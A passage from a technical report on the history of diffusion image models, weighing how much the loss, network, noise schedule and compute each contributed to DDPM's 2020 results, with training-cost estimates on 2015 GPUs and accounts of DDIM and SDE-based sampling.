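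The earlier rows are even more lopsided. The first 900 reverse steps determine the picture to within about 12 brightness levels and use only 3% of the bits. The last hundred steps use the other 97% to set the exact pixel values. Improving the overall layout of the images would therefore barely change the likelihood, while modelling faint grain better could improve it a lot. Nichol and Dhariwal also found that the steps with the least noise contribute most to the bound.

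Ho and colleagues confirmed that the main features of an image are settled early. They ran the reverse process on a model of celebrity faces, stopped partway, and completed the same image several times with different random noise. Faces completed from the same image at step 1,000 had little in common. Those completed from a later stage shared attributes such as pose, hair colour and facial expression, and Ho and colleagues concluded that these are already encoded at step 750. At that step, the forward process multiplies the original image by only 0.06, and the result looks like pure noise to a viewer.

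## Which change did the work

The 2020 model differed from the 2015 one in its objective, its network and its training settings, such as the optimiser and dropout. Ho and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective by training the same network on CIFAR-10 with different objectives. They did not test the network or the training settings in the same way, but experiments by other groups provide some of the missing evidence.

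### The 2020 ablation

An ablation is a set of experiments that changes one ingredient at a time. In this one, the network predicted either the mean of the next, less noisy image or the noise itself:

| Network predicts | Loss | Variance of the reverse steps | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Variational bound | Learned | 7.28 | 23.69 |
| Mean | Variational bound | Fixed | 8.06 | 13.22 |
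| Mean | Plain squared error | Fixed | Unstable | Unstable |
| Noise | Variational bound | Fixed | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| Noise | Plain squared error (the simple loss) | Fixed | 9.46 | 3.17 |

When Ho and colleagues trained on the variational bound, predicting the noise instead of the mean did not improve the results. The FID rose from 13.22 to 13.51 (lower is better), and the Inception score fell slightly. Dropping the bound's weights then cut the FID to 3.17. They trained each final model only once, so the difference of 0.3 may be chance, but the later drop is far too large for that.

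Noise prediction still mattered when training with the plain squared error. When the network predicted the mean instead, training was unstable, and the images were so poor that their scores fell outside the normal range.

The reason is hard to pin down, because changing what the network predicts also changes how much each noise level counts. A plain squared error on the mean, or on the clean image, is the same as a weighted error on the noise. Under the 2020 schedule, the weights relative to step 500 are:

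| Loss | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bound | 91 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plain error on the mean | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Plain error on the noise (the simple loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain error on the clean image | 0.000009 | 0.01 | 1 | 2,100 |

The plain error on the mean weights the noise levels far more evenly than the bound does, so too much emphasis on faint noise can't explain the failure. Precision may be part of the problem, because the correct mean is almost identical to the noisy image that the network receives, and an error in the mean becomes roughly 50 to 160 times larger when converted into an error in the noise. But the same is true under the bound, where predicting the mean worked. The ablation doesn't include the combination that would isolate the effect of the target, which is a network trained to predict the mean with its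 errors rescaled to match the weights of the simple loss.

Ho and colleagues mention that predicting the clean image gave worse samples early on, but they don't say which loss they used. If they used the plain squared error on the clean image, the noisiest step had about 250 million times the weight of the least noisy one, as the last row of the table shows. In that case, the trial is very weak evidence about the target itself.

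Fixing the variances nearly halved the FID, from 23.69 to 13.22. Nichol and Dhariwal later showed that learned variances aren't harmful in themselves. Their network interpolated between the two theoretical limits, βₜ and β̃ₜ, on a logarithmic scale, which kept the variance within a narrow range. With 4,000 steps and the 2020 schedule, the FID on CIFAR-10 was 2.90 with fixed variances and 3.07 with learned ones. The instability in 2020 therefore came from how the network expressed the variance. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had expressed it as a correction to βₜ, so their version may have behaved better or worse than the one that scored 23.69.

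### How much the network and the recipe contributed

An FID of 13.22 was better than the 14.7 BigGAN scored in 2018 with class labels and the 21.7 SNGAN scored without them. The model that scored 13.22 predicted the mean and used the variational bound, as in 2015, but with a fixed schedule and fixed variances. Judged by FID, an objective close to the 2015 one was enough to match leading GANs from 2018 once it had the 2020 network and recipe. But the model's Inception score was 8.06, lower than BigGAN's 9.22.

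It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement since 2015 this represents, because the 2015 model has no published FID. The models can be compared on likelihood, however. Ho and colleagues list the 2015 model at no more than 5.40 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, but that figure appears to come from a mix-up of units, and van den Oord and colleagues give 4.20. The 2020 model trained on the bound scored 3.70, which is better than either. Switching to the simple loss worsened the score slightly, to 3.75. The gain in likelihood therefore came from the network, the recipe and minor changes such as the fixed variances, not from the simple loss.

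The 2020 network also beat the 2019 score model (FID 25.32) without the simple loss, but this comparison is less fair than it looks. The 2020 sampler adds no noise at its last step, while the published score of the 2019 model comes from images with a trace of noise left in. How much this matters became clear when Jolicoeur-Martineau, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation*, trained two networks with the same score-matching loss. One was the RefineNet design of Song and Ermon, and the other was the U-Net of Ho and colleagues without its step-number input. Both trained for 300,000 updates and used the same kind of Langevin sampler. The FIDs below come from 10,000 images, which makes them somewhat higher than the usual 50,000 would:

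| Network | FID without final denoising | FID with final denoising |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 33.7 | 10.9 |
| U-Net of 2020 | 20.0 | 5.6 |

Changing the network roughly halved the FID measured after final denoising. The denoising step, which removes noise too faint for people to see, lowered the FID more, by about two thirds or slightly over. Denoising doesn't always help, and it made the original 2019 model's score worse. Even so, FIDs aren't comparable between models that treat the last step differently.

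With 50,000 images, the U-Net trained on the score-matching loss reached an FID of 3.65, close to the 3.17 that Ho and colleagues reached after training for 800,000 updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues concluded that the 2020 diffusion model had outperformed Song and Ermon's follow-up mainly because of its network and the final denoising.

Ho and colleagues list other differences from the score models that they believed improved the images. Their forward process shrinks the pixel values as it adds noise, and their sampler takes its step sizes from the forward process instead of from manual tuning. The model that scored 3.65 had neither feature, so on CIFAR-10 these differences seem to have mattered much less than the network. However, the older sampler needed more care. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tuned its step size to about two significant figures for each setup.

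Together, the experiments fill three of the four combinations of network and weighting:

| Network | FID with the variational bound | FID with equal weight on every noise level |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | – | 10.87 |
| U-Net of 2020 | 13.51 | 3.17 (diffusion) or 3.65 (score matching) |

In the bottom row, the new weighting improved the FID about fourfold, and in the right-hand column, the new network improved it about threefold. If the two effects multiplied, the missing combination would score around 40, but effects like these often don't multiply exactly.

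The answer also depends on which earlier work is the starting point. Song and Ermon had weighted all noise levels equally since 2019, so their work mainly lacked the network, while the 2015 paper lacked both the weighting and the network.

Some of the improvement that seems to come from better network design could instead come from extra computation per image. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues attribute the heavy computation in their experiments mainly to the networks they used.

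### Which parts existed in 2015

Ho and colleagues invented none of the main parts of their network or recipe:

| Part | First published | Available in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | Around 1990 | Yes |
| Dropout | 2012 | Yes |
| Adam, the optimiser | 2014 | Yes |
| U-Net | 2015 | Yes |
| Residual blocks | December 2015 | Only just |
| Wide residual blocks | 2016 | No |
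| PixelCNN++, whose U-Net they adapted | 2017 | No |
| Self-attention and the sinusoidal embedding, from the Transformer | 2017 | No |
| Group normalisation | 2018 | No |

Some of the later parts look replaceable. Group normalisation, which keeps the activations inside a network at a steady scale, replaced weight normalisation, a 2016 technique, because it made the program simpler. Batch normalisation, which serves a similar purpose, was available from early 2015. The sinusoidal embedding wasn't essential either, as the score-matching version reached 3.65 without giving the network the noise level. In that version, noise makes the pixel values larger, so the network could easily infer the noise level from the image.

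The optimiser is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with RMSprop, and Ho and colleagues tried both RMSprop and Adam early on and chose Adam. Dropout improved the 2020 images, but it was already available in 2015.

The network's overall architecture seems to have mattered a great deal. In early experiments by Nichol and Dhariwal, a residual network that kept the image at full resolution throughout had a better likelihood than the U-Net but a worse FID. In 2019, Song and Ermon's plainer network, which lacked a U-Net's direct links between layers of equal resolution, had failed to produce meaningful images. The original U-Net already used these links and shrank the image, so a researcher could have used both techniques in 2015.

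Residual blocks and self-attention are harder to judge. Residual blocks make deep networks much easier to train, and they were introduced the month after the 2015 diffusion paper was last revised. None of the experiments described here removed residual blocks or self-attention from the 2020 network, so it is unclear how close a U-Net built only from parts available when the 2015 paper was written would have come to the 2020 results.

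### Later tests of the loss and the noise schedule

Nichol and Dhariwal ran the most direct check on the simple loss. They wanted better likelihoods, so they gave the bound every advantage they could. They sampled the steps with large terms more often to make training less erratic, and they let the network learn the variances. For comparison they used a hybrid loss, in which the simple loss trains the predicted noise and the bound, multiplied by 0.001, trains only the variances. Both losses used the same network, 4,000 steps and the same schedule:

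| Dataset and number of updates | Loss | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 | Hybrid | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 | Bound | 2.94 | 11.47 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 200,000 | Hybrid | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 200,000 | Bound | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1,500,000 | Hybrid | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1,500,000 | Bound | 3.53 | 40.1 |

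The fourfold gap in the 2020 ablation therefore came from which noise levels the loss emphasises, not from erratic training or fixed variances. More training didn't close the gap. On ImageNet, the FID with the bound was about twice that with the hybrid loss after both 200,000 and 1.5 million updates. Even with seven and a half times as much training, the bound produced worse images than the hybrid loss had after the shorter run. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that changing the formulation achieved something that extra compute did not.

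The noise schedule mattered less. Nichol and Dhariwal found that the 2020 schedule destroys small images too quickly. Skipping up to a fifth of the reverse process, starting from the noisy end, hardly affected the FID on ImageNet. They proposed a cosine schedule, which removes the image more evenly:

ᾱₜ = f(t) / f(0), with f(t) = cos²( (t/T + 0.008) / 1.008 · π/2 )

"Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2021) replaced the linear noise schedule of 2020 with a cosine schedule. This lowered the FID on ImageNet from 31.3 to 27.0 but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 2.90 to 3.05. Halfway through the cosine schedule, ᾱ, the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains, is 0.49. That is close to the 0.5 of the fixed schedule in the 2015 paper's footnote, and well above the 0.08 of the 2020 schedule.

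### Later tests of the prediction target

The choice of target and the choice of loss were hard to separate in the 2020 ablation. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) separates such models into components that researchers can change independently. It examines two families of model, both of which originally predicted the noise. One descends from the 2020 diffusion model and scales down the image's pixel values as it adds noise. The other descends from the 2019 score model and adds noise without scaling them down.

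The replacement target depends on the noise level. If x is the noisy image, σ the strength of the noise relative to the image, and F the network, the estimate of the clean image is

D(x, σ) = c_skip · x + c_out · F(c_in · x, σ), with c_skip = 0.25 / (σ² + 0.25)

where c_in and c_out keep the network's input and target at a constant typical size. The 0.25 is the variance of the pixel values. When σ is 0.01, c_skip is 0.9996, so the formula keeps the noisy image almost unchanged and the network only has to supply the noise to take away. When σ is 10, c_skip is 0.0025, and the network has to supply nearly the whole clean image. In between, it predicts a mixture. The reason for the change is that a network that always predicts noise has its errors multiplied by σ when the program calculates the clean image, which is a serious problem when the noise is strong.

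Karras and colleagues added their changes one after another. The table shows the FID after each, for models without class labels:

| Change | CIFAR-10, 2020 family | CIFAR-10, 2019 family | Faces 64 × 64, 2020 family | Faces 64 × 64, 2019 family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.01 | 3.77 | 3.39 | 25.95 |
| Retuned basic settings | 2.51 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 22.53 |
| More capacity at high resolution | 2.31 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 41.62 |
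| New target and scaling | 2.29 | 3.10 | 2.94 | 3.39 |
| New loss | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 2.81 |
| Altered copies of training images | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.39 | 2.53 |

Abandoning pure noise prediction made almost no difference to the 2020 family. The 2019 family had also predicted noise but improved much more on faces, so its improvement probably has another cause. Its network had received images whose pixel values grew with the noise, up to a hundredfold or more, and the new scaling corrected this. The diffusion models of 2015 and 2020 avoided the problem by scaling down the pixel values at every step.

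The new loss lowered the FID in every column. It weights errors in the network's output equally at all noise levels, but most training examples get noise levels from the middle of the range, typically about 38 on the 0–255 scale. Karras and colleagues chose this range after measuring where training reduced the loss. At very low noise levels, the noise is hard to detect and irrelevant to the picture. At very high levels, the best possible answer is close to the dataset average, so there is little to learn.

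As in 2020, the new target alone brought little gain, and the new loss then brought a clear one. Karras and colleagues say the main benefit of their target and scaling was more robust training, which let them redesign the loss without causing other problems. Noise prediction may have helped in the same way in 2020, by making it possible to train with a plain squared error.

Routine changes also mattered. On CIFAR-10, retuning the settings and moving capacity to the high-resolution layers lowered the 2020 family's score from 3.01 to 2.31, almost three times the gain from the new loss. By the end, the two families differed only in their networks and scored practically the same on CIFAR-10, so the choice between well-developed networks no longer mattered much on that dataset.

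Li and He's Transformers did better when they predicted the clean image, which further weakens the case for noise prediction. Noise prediction is neither necessary for good images nor enough to guarantee them. Kingma and Gao's proof concerns reweighted losses. The simple loss only partly meets their condition, but it is still closer to the 2015 objective than its effect on the images would suggest.

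### What a test in 2015 could have shown

Testing the complete 2015 method in a modern network, and the simple loss in the 2015 network, would separate the effects of the objective and the network more cleanly. None of the studies above ran either experiment. The 2020 models trained on the bound to predict the mean come close to the first, and their FIDs of 13.22 and 23.69 suggest that the 2015 method would have produced respectable images with a better network.

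The result of the second experiment is harder to predict, because the value of an idea can depend on the network. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also tried adding a GAN-style loss, which rewards denoised images that a second network classifies as real. This lowered the FID from 10.9 to 9.5 with the RefineNet but raised it from 5.6 to 6.1 with the 2020 U-Net. The simple loss could instead help a strong network a lot and a weak one only a little, because it emphasizes very noisy pictures, where what matters most is the overall layout, which the 2015 network was poorly suited to capturing.

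A researcher who had tried the simple loss in 2015 might also have rejected it. Likelihood was a standard way to compare such models, and Nichol and Dhariwal's results show that training on the bound gives better likelihoods. Comparing training losses would not have helped either. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so even a perfect network makes some errors, and how much these add to the loss depends on how the loss is weighted. Raw losses with different weights therefore need not rank models correctly, as Raju and Zhang (2026) show in *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching*. FID, the score on which the simple loss clearly won, did not appear until 2017. The researcher could still have judged the images by eye, but if the network produced only coloured blobs, a better loss might have improved them only slightly.

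## The compute it took, counted on 2015 hardware

Training the 2020 CIFAR-10 model took about 3.7 exaFLOP (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations). A single high-end graphics card from 2015 could have done this in two to four weeks. Choosing which model to train took more compute, because Ho and colleagues had to try several versions first. The compute and time estimates are this report's own, as are any below without a named source.

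### The final training run

The calculation starts with one image passing through the network once. Fang, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models*, list 6.1 billion multiply-adds for this pass. A multiply-add counts as two operations under the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which makes 12.2 billion FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Ho and colleagues made 800,000 updates with 128 images each, so the total is

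800,000 × 128 × 12.2 billion × 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The running time provides a check on the estimate of 3.7 exaFLOP. Ho and colleagues trained the model in 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, a Google machine with four machine-learning chips, which they describe as similar to eight V100 graphics cards. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second for each chip, so the machine could have done at most 19 exaFLOP in that time. The estimate implies that it ran at about 20% of its peak, which is plausible for a small network working on tiny images.

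The obvious 2015 card for comparison is Nvidia's Titan X. It cost $999 and had 12 GB of memory and a peak speed of 7 teraFLOP per second, according to eWeek's *Nvidia CEO Wraps New GPU, Development Boards in Deep Learning*. Real programs never reach the peak, so the training time depends on the speed they manage in practice:

| Speed of one Titan X | Basis | Time for 3.7 exaFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 teraFLOP per second | Measured on a speech recogniser in 2015 | 14 days |
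| 1.8 teraFLOP per second | Implied by Nvidia's training time for AlexNet | 24 days |
| 1.4 teraFLOP per second | 20% of peak, as on the TPU | 31 days |

The first speed comes from *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which describes a speech recogniser built at Baidu by a team that put great effort into making its training program fast. The second comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who said at the card's launch that it could train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, in three days. Training AlexNet took about 0.5 exaFLOP, so the card would have averaged 1.8 teraFLOP per second if he meant the full training run. This speed is probably closer to what an ordinary research group would have achieved. The estimates below use 3 teraFLOP per second, so an ordinary group might have needed up to twice as long.

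Runs of this length were normal in 2015. TechPowerUp reprinted an Nvidia announcement in which a customer reported training a network for about sixteen days on one Titan X. A laboratory with more money could buy a ready-made machine with four of the cards for $15,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia tears wraps off GeForce Titan X (again) and $10,000 GPU brain* (2015). If the work divided perfectly, four cards would finish in 3.6 days. A week is more realistic, because Nvidia's engineers trained AlexNet only a little over twice as fast on four cards as on one.

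Memory would probably not have been an obstacle either. The weights, their gradients, the optimiser's two running averages and the averaged copy used for generating images add up to five sets of 35.7 million numbers, or 0.7 GB. Most of the memory goes to intermediate results, which the program has to keep for the backward pass. With 128 channels at full resolution, one layer's results for a batch of 128 images take 67 MB. The whole network stores the equivalent of roughly 100 such layers, or about 7 GB, which fits on a 12 GB card. If it didn't fit, the program could process each batch in two halves and add the gradients, with almost no extra computation.

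### Other training runs of the time

Several well-known networks from 2015 or earlier took more compute than the 2020 diffusion model. The figures for the image classifiers below use the same method, with the number of training examples from each network's original paper:

| Model | Year | Training examples | FLOP per forward pass | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 108 million | 1.4 billion | 0.5 exaFLOP |
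| VGG-16 | 2014 | 95 million | 31 billion | 9 exaFLOP |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 154 million | 23 billion | 10 exaFLOP |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | – | – | Tens of exaFLOP |
| **Diffusion model for CIFAR-10** | **2020** | **102 million** | **12 billion** | **3.7 exaFLOP** |

GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier from 2014, took less compute to train. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), one pass through the training data took about 2.6 times as many operations as with AlexNet. If GoogLeNet trained for as many passes as AlexNet, it needed about 1.2 exaFLOP in total.

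VGG-16 is the most useful comparison because it came from a university. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman trained it at Oxford on four graphics cards donated by Nvidia. It was one of six versions of different depths, each of which took two to three weeks to train. Together they used roughly 40 exaFLOP, more than ten times as much as the final CIFAR-10 run of 2020.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) puts the training compute of record-setting models between 2009 and 2016 at 0.06 to 3 exaFLOP, so the 2020 diffusion model would have been slightly above the top of that range. But the range understates what laboratories could run at the time, since VGG-16, ResNet-152 and Deep Speech 2 all exceeded it.

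Only a rough comparison with the 2015 diffusion model is possible, because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues do not report their hardware or training time. The long CIFAR-10 run they published with their code used 85 million noisy examples. Training its network would have taken about 0.3 exaFLOP with 3-by-3-pixel filters, or about 0.9 exaFLOP with 5-by-5-pixel filters. The 2020 run used between 4 and 11 times as much compute. Nearly all the increase came from more computation per image, since the number of examples rose by only a fifth.

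A factor of 4 to 11 is small by the standards of the period, so the final CIFAR-10 run would have been practical on 2015 hardware. This holds even if the operation count is badly wrong, because the TPU could not have done more than 19 exaFLOP during the run. Four Titan X cards could have done that much in 18 days if the work divided perfectly among them.

### The larger images

The models for images of 256 by 256 pixels were far more expensive. Fang and colleagues list 248.7 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, about 41 times as many as for CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues trained on batches of 64 images, at 2.2 updates per second on the same TPU:

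| Images | Updates | Compute | TPU v3-8 | One Titan X | Four Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.5 million | 48 exaFLOP | 2.6 days | 184 days | 46 days |
| Churches | 1.2 million | 115 exaFLOP | 6.3 days | 442 days | 111 days |
| Cats | 1.8 million | 172 exaFLOP | 9.5 days | 663 days | 166 days |
| Bedrooms | 2.4 million | 229 exaFLOP | 12.6 days | 884 days | 221 days |

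These figures imply that the TPU ran at 43% of its peak speed, about twice as efficiently as on the small images. The figure for churches may be too low, because Fang and colleagues list 4.4 million updates for the trained church model they worked from, while Ho and colleagues report 1.2 million. The larger bedroom model, with about 256 million parameters, trained for only 1.15 million updates, so it probably took about as much compute in total as the smaller one.

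Memory would also have been a nuisance. Each of the TPU's eight cores had 16 GB and handled eight images at a time, so a Titan X, with less memory, would have had to process each batch a few images at a time.

Few university groups could have trained the bedroom model in 2015. Matching the TPU's 12.6 days would have taken about 70 Titan X cards working at full efficiency, or 18 four-card machines costing $270,000 in total. A large company could have trained it. Baidu usually trained each speech model on 8 or 16 cards, and Amodei and colleagues tested part of their system on up to 128.

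The faces are among the most striking images in the 2020 paper, the kind Ho needed to get attention, yet they took the least compute of the large images. Their model took 48 exaFLOP, not much more than Oxford's six VGG networks. If a determined university group had already known what to train, it could have trained that model in 2015 by running a four-card machine for a month and a half.

### The cost of scoring the images

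Ho and colleagues generated 256 CIFAR-10 images in 17 seconds, so the 50,000 images needed for one FID score took about 55 minutes. Each image required 1,000 passes through the network, for a total of 0.6 exaFLOP, or a sixth of the training compute. The same sampling would have taken a Titan X 2.4 days.

It is unclear how often they measured the FID during training. If they ran a full evaluation every 100,000 updates, the eight evaluations would have taken more compute than the training, adding 19 days to a two-week run on one Titan X.

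Computing a full FID for the larger images would have taken a small group too long. Generating 50,000 bedroom images took about 33 hours on the TPU and would have taken 96 days on a Titan X. FID did not exist in 2015, and judging images by eye would have required much less compute. Generating a sheet of 64 CIFAR-10 images would have taken about four minutes on a Titan X. Generating 1,000, the number Song and Ermon used to choose between saved versions of their network, would have taken just over an hour.

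### The search for the right model

The total cost of the search is uncertain because Ho and colleagues do not say how many models they trained. They do describe a number of the trials, most of them on CIFAR-10:

- three shapes of noise schedule
- four dropout rates, from 0.1 to 0.4
- training with and without randomly mirrored images
- two optimisers
- six combinations of prediction target and loss
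- an early attempt at predicting the clean image

If they changed one thing at a time, this comes to at least 14 different setups. The true number of runs was probably much higher, since papers rarely mention runs that failed because of programming errors or early designs that led nowhere. Many of the runs were probably also shorter than the final one. The table shows what full-length runs would have cost:

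| Work on CIFAR-10 | Compute | TPU v3-8 | One Titan X | Four Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full training run | 3.7 exaFLOP | 10.6 hours | 14 days | 3.6 days |
| 14 full runs, each with one FID | 61 exaFLOP | 6.7 days | 235 days | 59 days |
| 100 full runs, each with one FID | 440 exaFLOP | 48 days | 4.6 years | 14 months |

The four-card figures are more realistic for a search than for a single run, because each card can train a different model and no run has to be split across cards.

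Ho and colleagues never varied the number of steps, the batch size or the rate at which they averaged the weights. They chose the CIFAR-10 learning rate without trying others, and lowered it for the large images only because training seemed unstable. Karras and colleagues later improved the FID considerably by retuning such settings. The method evidently worked well without careful tuning, which makes it more likely that a group with less hardware could have found a good version.

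The trials could also have been much smaller. Fang and colleagues trained a reduced version of the network from scratch, with 19.8 million parameters and 3.4 billion multiply-adds per pass. Its FID was 9.88 after 100,000 updates, better than BigGAN's 14.7, and 5.68 after 500,000. The full model scored 4.19 under the same conditions, including a faster sampling method that needs only 100 steps. If they used batches of 128 images, the 100,000-update run took about 0.26 exaFLOP, or one day on a Titan X.

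A single day on a $999 card could therefore have been enough to show that the 2020 recipe worked, which is a strong argument against compute as the main obstacle. But Fang and colleagues started from a recipe already known to work, including network parts invented after 2015. Someone searching in 2015 would have spent many such days on recipes that failed, without knowing whether the cause was the loss, the network, a programming error or too short a run.

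### What faster trials may have changed

On this workload, the TPU was about 33 times as fast as a Titan X. A researcher could start a full run in the evening and see the results the next morning instead of two weeks later. Because experiments build on one another, someone who sees that predicting the clean image gives poor samples can try predicting the noise the next day and change the weighting the day after. Extra cards allow more trials in parallel, but they don't shorten the wait before the next decision as much as a faster machine does.

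In 2015, Amodei and colleagues wrote that their ability to test ideas depended on training models quickly. They made their system seven times as fast so that experiments would take days instead of weeks. One of their models would have taken three to six weeks to train on one graphics card, but took three to five days on 8 or 16.

Ho and colleagues got their TPUs free through Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. They do not say how many they had, so they may have run several experiments at once. A university group had no access to anything comparable in 2015. According to the chip-design company Cadence, the TPUs that Google deployed that year could only run trained models, and the version that Ho and colleagues used did not reach cloud customers until 2018.

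Soon after the 2015 paper, large companies had enough compute for far bigger searches than the diffusion search would have needed. Epoch AI estimates that Google Brain, the group Sohl-Dickstein joined, used 2,200 exaFLOP and 800 chips for a project published in November 2016. The project was on a different problem, using a program to search for good image classifiers for CIFAR-10, but the same compute would have been enough to train the 2020 diffusion model almost 600 times on that dataset.

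It is less certain that a university group in 2015 could have managed the search than the final run. Fourteen full-length trials would have occupied a four-card machine for about two months, and a hundred for more than a year. With trials of a day or two, the same machine could have tested about a hundred setups in one to two months. The search was feasible for a group that kept its trials small, but slow and risky for a method whose best pictures were still coloured blobs. By 2020, cheaper computing had made that risk much easier to take.

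## Faster sampling, guidance and larger training runs, 2020 to 2022

In mid-2020, diffusion models matched the best GANs on small images but not on large ones, and were far slower. Generating 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card took about 20 hours, whereas a GAN needed less than a minute. At 256 by 256 pixels, the same number of images could have taken nearly 1,000 hours. Two years later, diffusion models had overtaken GANs on ImageNet and were generating images from written descriptions. Much of this progress came from new formulas, several of which reduced the compute needed for a given result. The largest training runs came at the end of this period, for models that generated images from text prompts.

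### Fewer steps with the same network

Those timings come from *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020). Jiaming Song and his co-authors at Stanford found a way to skip most of the 1,000 steps without retraining the network.

"Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models" (2020) showed that the simple loss depends on how noisy an image is at each step, but not on how the successive noisy versions of the same image are related. Many forward processes therefore lead to the same loss, and one trained network can serve all of them. Each forward process has its own reverse process, and some of these are much shorter.

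To go from step t to any earlier step s, the program first estimates the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

It then adds noise back at the lower level:

xₛ = √ᾱₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₛ − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, z is fresh noise, and σ sets how much of the noise is fresh. One choice of σ gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ to zero gives the denoising diffusion implicit model, or DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the finished image.

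The pixel from the earlier example was 0.089 after 250 steps. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −0.5, the first formula recovers the original value of 0.6. The second then gives 0.947 × 0.6 − 0.321 × 0.5 = 0.408 for step 100, which matches the earlier table. With perfect estimates, the program could jump straight to the clean image. But the network can only estimate an average over the many clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so the program has to go through intermediate steps and estimate again at each one.

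Jiaming Song and colleagues tested the samplers on one CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the FID for each number of steps. The two right-hand columns use the two variances that Ho and colleagues had considered, and the last is the one behind their published result:

| Steps | DDIM | 2020 sampler, variance β̃ₜ | 2020 sampler, variance βₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 367.43 |
| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 133.37 |
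| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 | 32.72 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.17 |

The published sampler is still the best with all 1,000 steps, but DDIM is clearly better with 100 or fewer, and it produces images of comparable quality 10 to 50 times faster than the full chain. The very large values in the last column are partly due to FID's sensitivity to faint leftover noise.

This step came entirely from an idea. DDIM shortened the chain without changing the training, unlike the two Montreal attempts of 2017, and its formula uses nothing that was unavailable in 2015. Faster sampling would not have made the coloured blobs of 2015 look like photographs, but it sped up experiments. Generating the images for one FID score on a Titan X would have taken less than six hours with 100 steps, instead of 2.4 days.

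### Noise levels as a continuous process

A month later, the student behind the 2019 score model and the inventor of the 2015 diffusion model published a joint account of both methods. Yang Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the separate noise levels with a continuous range. The forward process becomes

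dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where dx is the change in the image over a very short time dt, f is a systematic push, dw is a tiny random jump, and g sets the size of the jumps. In the diffusion model of 2020, f is −½β(t)·x, which shrinks the pixel values, and g is √β(t). In the score model of 2019, f is zero, so the process only adds noise.

Brian Anderson had shown in 1982 that such a process has an exact reversal:

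dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

Time runs backwards here, so dt is negative, and dw̄ is again a random jump. The only unknown in the equation is the score of the noisy images at time t, ∇ log pₜ(x), so a network that estimates the score, or equivalently the noise, is enough to generate images.

There is also a deterministic equation that gives the same distribution of images at every moment:

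dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt

The probability flow equation uses only half the score term, because it adds no fresh noise for the other half to offset. Each image follows a smooth path, and standard numerical solvers can take long steps wherever the path is nearly straight. Yang Song and colleagues used a general-purpose solver from 1980 and cut the number of network passes by more than 90% without visibly harming the images. DDIM is a way of solving a special case of this equation.

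Following a smooth path backwards also makes it possible to calculate the likelihood itself instead of a bound. By this method, the 2020 diffusion model scored 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Its bound had been 3.75, though the two calculations treat whole-number pixel values differently. The best new model scored 2.99.

The best FID on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.20, with an Inception score of 9.89. This model used no class labels, yet it beat the 2.42 that the best GAN had achieved with them. Published results for the intermediate versions show where the improvement came from:

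| Version | FID, 2020 diffusion family | FID, 2019 score family |
|---|---|---|
| Best model from mid-2020 | 3.17 | 10.87 |
| New network and sampler | 2.78 | 2.45 |
| Continuous noise levels in training | 2.55 | 2.38 |
| Twice the depth | 2.41 | 2.20 |

Training on continuous noise levels improved the FID by 0.07 to 0.23. Doubling the depth, which roughly doubles the compute per image, improved it by another 0.14 to 0.18. The largest gain came from the new network and sampler in the score family, whose earlier network had been weak. The new sampler followed each reverse step with a Langevin step to correct errors. In a separate test, adding the Langevin step lowered the score family's FID from 4.98 to 3.62 but took twice as many passes. It made almost no difference to the diffusion family.

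The equations therefore did little to improve the CIFAR-10 score directly. They were more useful for putting two separate methods into one framework, so researchers could swap parts between them.

### Steering with a classifier

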